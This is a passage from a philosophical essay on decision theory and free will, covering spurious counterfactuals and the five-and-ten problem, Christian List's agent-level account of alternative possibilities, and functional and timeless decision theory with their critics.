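The same trouble arises with probabilities. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that act a probability of zero, and the formula for EDT then divides by zero. A natural suggestion is that real agents are never certain what they will do, if only because hardware can fail.

That gives the formula an answer, though not necessarily a good one. Suppose an agent is confident it will take the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would then be evidence that it had gone insane, with many bad consequences. If it always goes left for that reason, it has judged the right path without learning anything about it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar agent that takes the best available act only when a cosmic ray hits it. Given that it takes this act, it would pay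 a significant sum to be reset.

Another suggestion is to make the agent occasionally try each act, at times it can't predict, so that it learns the consequences from experience. *Embedded Agency* accepts that this often works, except when others can predict the agent. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so an experiment could make stealing look profitable even though a person who steals as a matter of policy would not get the job.

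A stranger remedy is the "chicken rule", which comes up in the discussion of *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*. An agent that proves it will take the $5 must take the $10 instead. A sound proof system will therefore never prove that the agent takes the $5, because the proof would make its own conclusion false. The rule keeps the agent from proving which act it won't perform, but it doesn't specify what would happen if the agent performed that act.

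### Two formal repairs

The output of a known program is a mathematical fact, like the sum on a calculator, so asking what would happen if the program returned something else assumes a logical impossibility. Philosophers call such a counterfactual a *counterpossible*. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, which is that much internet security would fail if P equalled NP. P = NP roughly means that a computer could quickly solve any puzzle whose solutions it can quickly check. The claim about security seems true even if P does not equal NP, as most experts expect. Standard logic cannot explain why, because by the principle of explosion any other claim about what follows from P = NP would be equally provable.

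Soares and Fallenstein's first repair uses a graph in which points stand for facts and arrows show how one fact depends on another. When two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In a causal graph the two acts are separate, so CDT changes one while holding the other fixed and recommends defecting. Soares and Fallenstein add a point for the output of the shared decision procedure, with an arrow to each act. Setting that point to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the procedure should return "cooperate". This method replaces one value and recalculates whatever depends on it, so it doesn't derive anything from a contradiction.

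The repair depends on having the right graph, and Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for drawing one. Such a method would have to recognise that two physical systems carry out the same procedure, even if one is written in an unfamiliar programming language or somebody has disguised it. It would also have to deal with imperfect copies. Against an opponent that matches the agent's act 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating should be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But the graph yields these figures only if it already shows how the opponent depends on the agent. Soares and Fallenstein also found no clear rule for how a change to one procedure should affect others that resemble it without referring to it.

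The second repair searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, instead of using the graph. The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts, looking for a proof that the act leads to that outcome, and returns the first act for which it finds a proof. In the game between identical programs, it finds no proof that either act yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

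This procedure also handles the five-and-ten problem. It first looks for an act that provably yields $10, and taking the $10 bill does. A sound system cannot contain a spurious proof that taking the $5 bill yields $10, because the procedure would then take the $5 bill and get only $5, making the proof's conclusion false. Soundness did not protect the earlier agent, because it relied on a conditional about the act it rejected, and that conditional was true simply because the agent did not take that act.

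Soares and Fallenstein concede that no computer could carry out the search in full, but they intend it as a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. More seriously, the search can't deal with chance, because it requires a proof that an act leads to a definite outcome, and it may find no proof if other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

The procedure can fail even in a simple case when it evaluates another program. Suppose that a program may return High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and that it always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so by the principle of explosion it also proves "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the search considers Med before High, it picks Med as the best act. The procedure gives correct advice about its own choice but may give bad advice about a program whose output it can work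 out. Someone who asks what another person should have done usually already knows what that person did, so the same problem can arise.

### Later attempts

Later researchers tried replacing proofs with estimates. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, using something like a market in which traders bet on the statements. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a form of spurious counterfactual also arises with logical inductors. A trader can bet that an act would turn out badly if the agent performed it. The resulting low price deters the agent from acting, so the market cancels the bet and the trader loses nothing. The trader can then repeat the bet in the next round.

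Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that the lengths of proofs might separate the real consequences of an act from the spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where one act yields 5, and another yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. There, a statement can meet the conjecture's test without describing what would intuitively have happened.

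Others restrict what information the agent may use. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests erasing information about the agent before evaluating its acts. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that the payoff of an act shouldn't depend on anything the agent infers from having decided on it. This should solve the five-and-ten problem, since a $10 bill is worth $10 whoever takes it. How to apply it to Newcomb's problem is less clear, because the contents of the opaque box depend on facts about the agent. Erasing all such facts leads to two-boxing, and a one-boxer would ask why those particular facts should be erased. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* looks for a replacement for logical counterfactuals instead of trying to repair them, arguing that a world in which a known program returns the wrong output is incoherent.

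### Which counterfactuals are correct?

These difficulties strengthen the objection that Yudkowsky's account of "could" explains why people feel free but doesn't say which counterfactuals are correct. Suppose someone wired up Drescher's agent wrongly, so that it predicted −100 for the fruit and 10 for the cliff. It would still list two acts, label both reachable and return the one with the higher number, so it would walk off the cliff. The account of "could" applies equally to this agent and the original. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar objection to the view that agents simply invent their counterfactuals. Intelligent agents do *something* to make decisions in the real world, and calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain what it is. Drescher said that a fully convincing argument would need a theory of what *would* be the case *if* an agent acted differently, and that he hadn't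 presented one.

McCarthy's paper suggests what seems the best reply. He says that the results an agent predicts are approximate situations, which leave out nearly everything, rather than complete states of the world. To predict a fall, the agent needs only a rough model of cliffs that takes the agent's movement as an input. The model doesn't include the agent's program or the causes of its choice, so assuming that the agent moves left contradicts nothing in the model. The model also needn't specify whether the past or the laws of physics would have been different. Some philosophers think that descriptions this coarse also leave several acts genuinely open.

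Such a model can be right or wrong, even though nobody will see this agent go left on this occasion. People can watch stones or other agents go over the edge, and the miswired predictions will fail every time. A counterfactual would then be correct if it came from a model that was reliable in cases like these. By this standard, "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is incorrect, because every agent in that universe that takes a $10 bill gets $10.

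*Embedded Agency* anticipates part of this reply. To treat the payoff as depending on the agent's act, someone must already have divided the world into the agent and everything else, and making that division is most of the difficulty. People seem to do it easily. A woman who knows she will take the $10 can see that taking the $5 instead would leave her $5 poorer, even if she might think she would have to be blind to do so. As of 2019, *Embedded Agency* could not explain how people do this.

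The reply is convincing for the cliff and banknote examples, where nothing else in the situation depends on the agent's decision. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer's model lets the forecast vary with the choice, while a two-boxer's model holds the contents of the box fixed. Both models fit the record of past games, in which one-boxers generally did better. They differ on what a one-boxer would have received by taking both boxes, which no record of past games could show.

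## Can an agent have alternatives when its atoms have none?

A good model of cliffs can support the claim that an agent would have fallen if it had gone left, without showing that going left was ever possible for the agent. The philosopher Christian List thinks that free agents need real alternatives. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that even in a deterministic world, where the particles that make up the world have only one possible future, a person may have several.

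### Why "if she wanted" is not enough

Yudkowsky treats "could" as a label in a search for a plan, and reads "I could do this" as "I could do this if I wanted". List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, rejects such conditional readings as too weak. His example is a drug addict for whom trying to resist is too hard. It may be true that the addict would succeed if he tried. But if determinism is true, the nearest situation in which he tries might be one where the universe began differently. List finds it implausible to say on that basis that the addict could have resisted, though he accepts that some compatibilists will disagree.

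List also adapts a logical test from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose an agent doesn't try to do something, and she can't do it if she doesn't try. It follows that she can't do it, but not that she would fail if she tried. So "she can" and "she would if she tried" don't mean the same thing.

List therefore wants it to be unconditionally possible for the agent to do something else. Determinism is a claim about what is *physically* possible, so it rules this out only if we add what List calls the *linking assumption*: if only one future is physically possible, then only one act is possible for the agent. He argues that this assumption is false.

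### Two microstates, one state of mind

In List's model, the world is a system that is in one state at each time. A *history* h gives the system's state h(t) at every time t, and Ω is the set of all histories that the laws of physics permit. Determinism means that histories in Ω never branch, so any two that agree at every time up to some time t are the same history.

The model also contains a set of agent-level states. A function σ (sigma) assigns one agent-level state to each microstate, so any difference at the agent level requires a physical difference. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*. σ can assign the same agent-level state to many microstates, so a physical difference doesn't always produce a difference at the agent level.

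Suppose Ruth is standing in her kitchen at 8:00. She likes tea and coffee, has both in the cupboard and hasn't decided which to make. Either of two microstates, m₁ or m₂, would realise this agent-level state. They differ only in some detail of her brain chemistry that a psychologist wouldn't mention. The laws of physics lead from m₁ to n₁ and from m₂ to n₂.

| | 8:00 | 8:01 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical history h₁ | m₁ | n₁ |
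| Ruth in h₁ | undecided | making tea |
| Physical history h₂ | m₂ | n₂ |
| Ruth in h₂ | undecided | making coffee |

Each physical history has only one continuation. The state "undecided" has two, since Ruth goes on to make tea in one history and coffee in the other. (In a longer example, the two histories would also have to match at the agent level at every time before 8:00.)

At both levels, List counts something as possible at a given time if it happens in at least one permitted history that matches the actual one up to that time. If the actual microstate is m₁, only h₁ matches at the physical level, so only tea is possible. At the agent level both histories match, so tea and coffee are both possible for Ruth. List and Pivato (2015) show in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science* that in a deterministic system, whatever is possible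 at a given time is also necessary at that time. It is therefore physically necessary that Ruth makes tea, but at the agent level it is possible but not necessary.

The example proves that physical determinism is consistent with branching at the agent level. It doesn't prove that real people have alternatives, because the result depends on σ. If a finer psychological description distinguished m₁ from m₂, perhaps by a slight craving for something bitter, the branching would disappear. A very coarse description, such as "is in the kitchen", would produce branching too easily. List thinks the right description is the one our best theory of human agency uses. Psychologists and economists describe people as choosing among several options, and he accepts this description because he thinks nobody can explain human behaviour without it.

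### From possibility to freedom

Branching also occurs in systems we don't consider free, such as the weather. In the Nautilus interview *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), List points out that today's weather, described in terms such as temperature, doesn't determine the weather a few days from now, even if every air molecule obeys deterministic laws.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List therefore adds two conditions to alternative possibilities. A free agent must have goals and beliefs and act on them in a more or less intelligible way, which the weather doesn't do. Her intentions and other mental states must also cause her actions, not merely accompany them. He holds that these conditions, together with alternative possibilities, are enough for free will.

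### Is the openness only ignorance?

The biologist Jerry Coyne objects to the step in the argument where the histories branch. In *Once more* (2019), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he argues that a person about to choose is in only one physical state. If Ruth is in m₁, she will make tea. The history that leads to coffee starts from m₂, which she isn't in. On this view, her choice looks open only because the description "undecided" leaves out the detail that settles it.

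List replies that this restates physical determinism, which he has already granted. Branching at the agent level means that the *agent-level* state doesn't fix what follows, and the definition rightly doesn't mention microstates. He also asks why the physical level should be the one that counts, since there might be no lowest level. He and Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism, and in such a world it would make no sense to ask which was true overall.

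List is right that the openness is not literally ignorance. Even if Ruth had a complete list of the particles in her kitchen, the state "undecided" would still have two continuations. But Coyne can restate his objection without mentioning ignorance, by asking why a fact about that *type* of state should give Ruth an alternative when she is in one particular microstate.

*No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 article in the Journal of the American Philosophical Association, develops this objection through the *consequence argument*. Nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, these together entail everything that anyone does, so nobody has any choice about what they do. Compatibilists usually reply that when we ask what someone could have done, we needn't hold every detail of the past fixed, or needn't hold the laws fixed. Many philosophers find both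 replies hard to accept. The article argues that List has to rely on the first reply without admitting it, since coffee is possible for Ruth only if we let the microphysical past vary.

List has claimed that the consequence argument confuses levels because it involves asking whether agents have a choice about physical facts. The article replies that such questions are not confused, since someone who presses a button at CERN may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in the collider. It also describes a video game in which two outcomes seem open to the player, but the present state of the code leads to only one. A player who discovered this would conclude that she never had the other option.

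The charge about this drawback seems correct, but it isn't fatal, because people ordinarily hold only rough circumstances fixed when they ask what someone could have done. Nobody who says that Ruth could have made coffee means to hold every molecule in her brain fixed. But other compatibilists could already give this reply, which makes List's kind of possibility look less different from theirs than he suggests. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List remains committed to a hypothetical notion of possibility. List's notion does handle the addict better than "if he wanted" does. If every microstate that realises the addict's state of mind leads to his taking the drug, he has no alternative in List's sense.

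*Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter, 2019) goes further and uses a probabilistic model to derive from physical determinism and List's assumptions that agents can't do otherwise. The kitchen example is consistent, so the derivation must rely on an assumption that the example doesn't satisfy. List could deny that he is committed to that assumption.

### The exclusion argument

Even if Ruth has alternatives, her intention to make tea might not cause anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this worry in the *exclusion argument*. When Ruth reaches for the tea, some physical state of her brain is sufficient to cause the movement. If that state fully accounts for the movement, we shouldn't add a separate mental cause, so her intention seems to play no part in causing it.

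List and the philosopher Peter Menzies answer that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. On this view, Ruth's intention causes her to make tea if she makes tea in the nearest situations where she has the intention and doesn't in the nearest situations where she lacks it. Her intention plausibly passes this test, but her exact brain state doesn't. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, she would have been in a different brain state, but she would still have intended to make tea and would have made it.

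In an interview with Nautilus, List accepted the interviewer's comparison of intentions to a switch and exact brain states to settings of a dial. Either device could determine where a taxi goes. The switch has two positions, Paddington and St Pancras. The dial is so sensitive that a slight nudge changes the destination and another nudge changes it back. Anyone who wanted to control the taxi would use the switch.

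List treats the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments in the same way. Libet found preparatory activity in the brain before his subjects were aware of intending to move. List replies that subjects can still call off the movement after this activity begins, so the activity doesn't reliably make the difference between moving and not moving.

Kim's defenders might object that by "cause" they mean whatever physically produces the movement, and that the neurons do this. The reply doesn't refute that claim, but it does answer the conclusion that intentions do nothing, since whether people have an intention regularly makes a difference to what they do. Someone might also object that the real difference-maker is physical after all: being in *one or another* of the brain states that realise the intention. List doubts that physical language can usually express this condition. There are uncountably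 many sets of physical states but only countably many finite expressions, so most sets have no description. That is weak evidence about intentions, because the sets of states that realise them are hardly a random sample. But his argument doesn't need this point. If the intention simply *is* that complicated physical condition, then the intention makes the difference, as he claimed.

### Does branching give the agent control?

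*Can Physics Make Us Free?* (2017) warns against treating an account of how decisions cause acts as an account of freedom. People who think determinism rules out free will can agree that we act on our decisions, but they doubt that we are free to decide differently.

In the kitchen example, Ruth's intention explains why she makes tea. But her agent-level past is the same in both histories, so the worry that an undetermined choice is only luck applies again at the agent level. The two histories differ because of the difference between m₁ and m₂, which she knows nothing about and can't adjust. The philosophers Alfred Mele and Gregg Caruso have raised this objection against List.

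List answers that having several options is different from choosing at random. A decision tree shows the acts a person could choose, not a set of chances, and she may have excellent reasons for choosing one of them. He says she controls her choice if she intentionally endorses the option and chooses it on that basis, another choice was possible, and her intention makes the difference to what she does.

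These conditions explain well why the tea is Ruth's own choice, but the endorsement and the intention seem to explain it by themselves. Suppose m₂ had been physically impossible, so that everyone in her agent-level state went on to make tea. Ruth would still have had the same thoughts, endorsed the same drink and made it for the same reasons, and it is hard to see what control she would have lost.

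The difficulty is sharper for a person with a settled preference, such as Ruth, who detests coffee. Nautilus quotes List as saying that options a rational person won't take are still available to her right up to the moment of choice. But in his formal model, an agent-level history is possible only if some permitted physical history realises it. So coffee is open to Ruth only if some microstate beneath her present state of mind leads to her making it. Perhaps there are a few, but they may be ones in which her brain misfires, like the cosmic ray that makes an agent do what it would normally avoid. The chance of a misfire doesn't give her more control. List could instead say that coffee is available because decision theorists count it as an option, whether or not any microstate leads to it. But his proof that alternatives are compatible with physical determinism wouldn't cover such an option.

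The model also gives Drescher's simulated agent no alternatives if we describe the agent by what it computes, because that computation does not branch. List concedes that free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency. He told Nautilus that sophisticated AI systems could in principle have free will. If such a system runs a deterministic program, he would presumably have to describe the agent at a coarser level than its program.

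The same concession matters for Newcomb's problem. If a predictor calculated an agent's choice from her microstate, both acts could still be open to her in List's sense, but only one would be if the predictor could infer her choice with certainty from her beliefs and aims. Both could still be open if the predictor judged by her character and was right 99% of the time. None of this would meet Panickssery's requirement that the agent be *physically* able to take the other option.

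### What an agent must be physically

The physicist Carlo Rovelli describes the same branching but draws a more modest conclusion. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he says that calling something an agent means leaving out some of the physical links that lead up to what it does. If we study how a gas heats up under pressure, a hand on a piston and a wind blowing air down a mountain are both agents, because we treat their behaviour as given. Rovelli calls a human being an *independent agent*, meaning one whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

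For such an agent, one large-scale past is compatible with several large-scale futures. This doesn't conflict with deterministic physics, because many microscopic histories fit each of those futures. Rovelli thinks our sense of an open future is accurate in this respect, but he concludes that agency is always "nothing else than ignoring some physical links". This conclusion is closer to Coyne's view than to List's.

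Rovelli also considers choices that people explain by their values or by moral rules. If these values or rules settle the choice, the agent resembles a chess computer whose rules fix its move, and nothing branches at the agent's level. If they don't, something else settles it, and Rovelli says this must be the microphysics. Neither case gives List what he wants, because the person's reasons fully explain her choice only where there is no branching.

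In Rovelli's simplest model of a choice, which involves no reasons, a hot object occasionally touches a colder world made up of N parts and passes some heat to one of them. Before the contact, the large-scale description doesn't determine which part will warm up, but afterwards anyone can see which one did. Picking one of N alternatives in this way generates log₂ N bits of information, or 3 bits if there are eight parts. According to Rovelli, this information requires a corresponding increase in entropy, roughly the disorder of the system. A choice therefore requires a difference in temperature, and there could be no agents in a world with the same temperature throughout. The model helps explain why agents affect the future and not the past, since entropy increases only towards the future. It also shows that branching has little to do with control, since nobody would say that the hot object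 controls which part it warms.

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set a more demanding standard. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate different acts, and reliably perform the act with the highest expected utility. To compare walking to work with taking the bus, she needs to use the same information about the weather and the timetable twice, so in effect she copies her model and tries out one act on each copy.

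Copying is trivial for an ordinary computer, but quantum mechanics forbids it for unknown quantum states. The proof is short. Let a machine correctly copy a particle in state |0⟩ and a particle in state |1⟩. A particle can also be in a combination of the two, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum processes are *linear*, which means that they act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine produces

a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

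Two genuine copies would instead be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two results agree only if a or b is zero. Approximate copying is possible, but the copies get worse as the number of acts to compare increases. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method for making two copies of any unknown state scores 5/6, and the score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows.

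Even an unlimited supply of perfect copies wouldn't solve the problem, because no quantum operation can reliably compare the results and carry out the better act. In one of Adlam and colleagues' examples, an agent can leave a particle alone, which gives a 75% chance of finding it in the state the agent wants, or flip it, which gives a 25% chance. The circuit they designed to choose between these acts achieves only about 62.5%, because it performs a mixture of them.

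Everyday objects avoid these limits because they constantly interact with their surroundings. This process, called *decoherence*, leaves them in states from a stable, known set, which can be copied freely. So an agent may consist entirely of quantum particles, but it can deliberate only where information has become stable enough to copy. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find free choice in an indefinite quantum state of the brain. Adlam and colleagues ask how a person in a quantum combination of intending one act and intending another could stop to consider a third.

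Their result gives some support to List's claim that we shouldn't look for agency among the fundamental particles. But their conditions are neutral about determinism and require only that an agent *model* several acts. A deterministic program like Drescher's can meet them by reusing the same information about its surroundings for each move.

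## Is the agent the procedure that makes the choice?

A deterministic program like Drescher's can run on two computers at once. If both receive the same information, they will compare the same acts and pick the same one. We could describe them as two agents who agree or as one agent who acts in two places. Yudkowsky and Soares based FDT on an idea close to the second description. One of Panickssery's critics went further and said that people *are* their decision procedures when they choose.

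### The argument

The case for identifying the agent with the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Deciding is carrying out a decision procedure.
2. Instances that carry out the same procedure correctly on the same inputs yield the same choice.
3. So if the procedure had yielded a different choice, all of those instances would have acted differently.
4. The agent is whatever settles the choice.
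5. Therefore the agent is the procedure, and a particular body or computer is one of its instances.

The first two steps are close to definitions. Step 3 is a counterfactual about a fixed procedure, so it has the same difficulties as the five-and-ten problem. Step 4 is the easiest to resist, because when a baker follows a recipe, we say that the baker made the cake, not the recipe.

FDT does not need step 4. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their talk of a logical object, which decision-makers implement, is meant only to simplify the exposition, and that they are agnostic about what computations ultimately are. Their theory requires only that a rational agent compare the possible outputs of her procedure rather than the possible movements of her body. Identifying her with the procedure would explain why she should do this, because the outputs would then be her own acts, wherever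 they occurred.

### Timeless decision theory

FDT grew out of the theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), which represents the decision-maker as an abstract computation that may have several instances. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, a man called Andy chooses after the predictor has run a simulation of him. Yudkowsky adds a node to the usual causal diagram for the computation that Andy and the simulation both carry out, and makes both of their choices depend on it. The computation works out how good the world would be given each output it could return. "One box" comes with a million dollars and "both boxes" with a thousand, so it returns "one box" in both Andy and the simulation. The simulation needn't be an exact copy, as long as it makes the same choice as Andy.

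EDT also recommends one-boxing, but the theories disagree about another of Yudkowsky's cases. Imagine a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also fond of chewing gum. The gum itself protects people slightly:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene, but only 10% of non-chewers do. Then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% of chewers die, compared with 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% of non-chewers. Chewing is strong evidence of having the gene, so the simple form of EDT advises against it. Timeless decision theory recommends chewing, as CDT does. The gene can only affect *which* computation a person's body carries out. It cannot change what that computation returns, any more than it can change the sum of two numbers. If a computation returned "chew", everyone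 who carried it out would chew with their genes unchanged, and fewer of them would die.

On this theory, the computation returns only one of the options, so an agent who considers the others has to imagine logically impossible worlds. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks CDT is worse, because it involves imagining Andy taking one box while an exact simulation of him takes two, a world that the person imagining it can already *know* to be impossible. A timeless agent doesn't know which of her imagined worlds are impossible until she has finished deciding.

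Yudkowsky adds that a timeless agent can test her predictions. If she tries the other option once, out of curiosity, she will get the result she predicted. A causal decision theorist would propose a different experiment, in which some outside force that the predictor didn't foresee presses the one-box button for a committed two-boxer. The box will then be empty, as CDT predicts. The outside force changes what the body does but not what the procedure returns, whereas a change of mind changes both. Yudkowsky's experiment is closer to ordinary deliberation, because people who deliberate are wondering what to decide, not what would happen if someone pushed them. A two-boxer can accept this and still insist that by the time Andy deliberates, it is too late to affect the simulation.

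### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defended it in The Journal of Philosophy. The 2017 paper states the rule as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- **P** is the agent's set of credences, which covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical events.
- **G** is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what.
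- **x** is what the agent has observed.
- **a** is one of her options.
- **V** is the utility of the outcome, and **E** is its expected value.
- **do(… = a)** is an instruction to set one variable to *a*, recalculate everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leave the rest alone.
- **argmaxₐ** picks out the option *a* for which the expected value is highest.

CDT can use the same method, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. CDT's rule is then to maximise E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where ACT is the agent's physical act and OBS is her observation. FDT instead sets the output of her procedure, given her beliefs and observations. This changes her act and anything else that depends on that output.

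"FDT(P, G, x)" appears on both sides of the rule. On the right it is only the name of a variable in the agent's model, and she can name an output before she knows what it is, so the rule isn't circular. The more serious problem is that somebody has to supply G, the graph that shows which things depend on the procedure. Soares and Fallenstein's earlier repair had the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

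Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The twins sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each cares only about her own winnings:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. CDT holds the twin's act fixed, so defecting pays $1,000 more whatever she does, just as two-boxing did. If both twins follow CDT, each leaves with $1,000.

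If the twins are deterministic and exactly alike, FDT treats them as Soares and Fallenstein's graph treated two identical programs, by setting the output on which both acts depend:

do(output = cooperate): both cooperate, and you get $1,000,000

do(output = defect): both defect, and you get $1,000

The procedure therefore returns "cooperate". The other two cells of the table are irrelevant because the two acts never differ in the graph.

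### Controlling a distant twin

Carlsmith (2021) gives a more vivid version in *Can you control the past?*. You are a deterministic AI system, and a perfect copy of you is in a distant room with a whiteboard and markers identical to yours. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself, which produces the payoffs in the table above. No signal could reach the copy before it chooses. Yet if you want some words to appear on its whiteboard, you only have to write them on yours. If you were offered ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail. Carlsmith concludes that, for practical purposes, you "control" what the copy does, although you don't cause it, and that defecting would be crazy.

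Two atoms that start with the same velocity in identical surroundings will move in the same way, but neither controls the other, so matching behavior is not enough for control. Unlike the atoms, the twins act as a result of comparing consequences, and each can take into account that the other is making the same comparison.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a harder problem. Carlsmith says the set-up rules out the mixed outcomes, so the twins can only both cooperate or both defect. But if the program is in fact going to defect, the set-up rules out mutual cooperation too. The commenter asked in what sense both matching outcomes are still possible. Yudkowsky's distinction between worlds that are impossible and worlds that the agent *knows* to be impossible gives a reasonable answer. Before she decides, the agent can rule out the mixed outcomes just from knowing that her twin is a copy.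 To rule out one of the matching outcomes, she would also have to know what she was going to choose.

Soares agrees with Carlsmith about cooperating but objects to the idea that one twin controls the other. He argues that if two instances are exactly alike and receive the same inputs, no further physical fact makes one of them "you". In his view, "you" refers to everything that carries out your procedure, so you act in both rooms and no influence has to travel between them.

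Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the smaller procedure she uses for a particular decision. Two strangers may work out a simple game by the same calculation and make the same move. If each then has to draw a picture that will make a child laugh, the pictures will almost certainly differ, because far more of each person's character affects the drawing. Soares says that the shared calculation governs both strangers in the game, and neither controls the other. Carlsmith found this way of speaking coherent but suspected that the disagreement was partly about words. The distinction makes no difference to what the twins should do, but it limits the conclusion that the agent is the procedure. A calculation that two strangers share can't be identical with either of them, and the money goes to the person rather than the calculation.

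In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov points out that an agent's policy can settle which instances of her exist. He imagines five distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, where copies of an agent write a whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its own number differs from the written one by at most 1. If the agent's procedure yields 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it yields 6, there is one copy, in room 5, and if it yields 7, all the rooms are empty. We therefore can't list the instances first and then ask what they should write, which is a problem for defining the agent as all of her instances taken together. Nesov concludes that it makes more sense to think of the agent as the algorithm than as one instance controlling the others, or all of them controlling each other.

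But his example leaves open which algorithm that is, a problem Nesov raises himself. An instance that thinks for too long, or tries to set aside too much of what it knows, may run a procedure that the other instances don't share and so lose its connection with them.

### Whose act is it?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) objects that FDT makes the agent ask the wrong question. Under CDT, she asks what would happen if she did A, whereas under FDT, she asks what would happen if *FDT recommended* A, which would affect everyone who ever followed the theory in the same situation.

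Schwarz uses a case of blackmail to show that these questions can have different answers. Somebody threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. FDT recommends refusing because the blackmailer is very good at predicting how people will react, and would probably have left you alone if FDT recommended refusal. But if she leaves you alone, there is no demand to refuse. FDT therefore gives refusing a high value based on a situation in which you don't refuse. That may be a sensible way to choose a policy, but it doesn't estimate what would happen if you refused.

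Schwarz's second case involves two different people. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that your credence that he followed FDT is 50%, and that a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable life 60 and never existing 0. If FDT recommended having a child, you would exist and be miserable, which is worth 60. If it recommended against, you would have a 50% chance of never having been born and a 50% chance of being happy, which is worth 50. So FDT recommends having the child. CDT treats your existence as settled, so it recommends against having the child, because a happy life is worth 100 and a miserable one only 60.

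A defender of FDT could answer that if you *are* the procedure, your father's decision was one of your own acts, and it is right to consider it in FDT. This answers the complaint that the question isn't about the agent, but the payoffs then look odd. If the procedure acts in your father's life as well as in yours, it is hard to see why only your happiness should count. This difficulty is easy to miss in the twin case, because whatever the procedure gains for one twin it also gains for the other. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar point about updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. That theory ranks whole world histories without marking anyone in them as "me", so it can't represent an agent who cares about herself but not her copies.

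Schwarz also asks why FDT needs to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is true of some possible agents and false of others, and involves no contradiction. This seems to work for Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who studied you would have noticed if you had been a different kind of agent.

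Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, that the agent ask what would happen if she used a different procedure, because she would still have to imagine everyone's predictions of her actual procedure changing to match. Schwarz's version avoids that problem when the predictor has examined the agent herself. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want their theory to cover instances of a procedure that share no history. Humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe might independently discover arithmetic and build calculators that agree, and they might arrive at the same decision procedure in the same way. If you had been a different kind of agent, the aliens would presumably have been just as they are. So Schwarz's suggestion works for the predictor but not for the independent twin, the case where the idea that the agent is the procedure is most needed.

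### Which procedure does a body carry out?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not.

| Keys pressed | Ordinary display | Foreign display |
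|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 − 6 | −4 | 4 |

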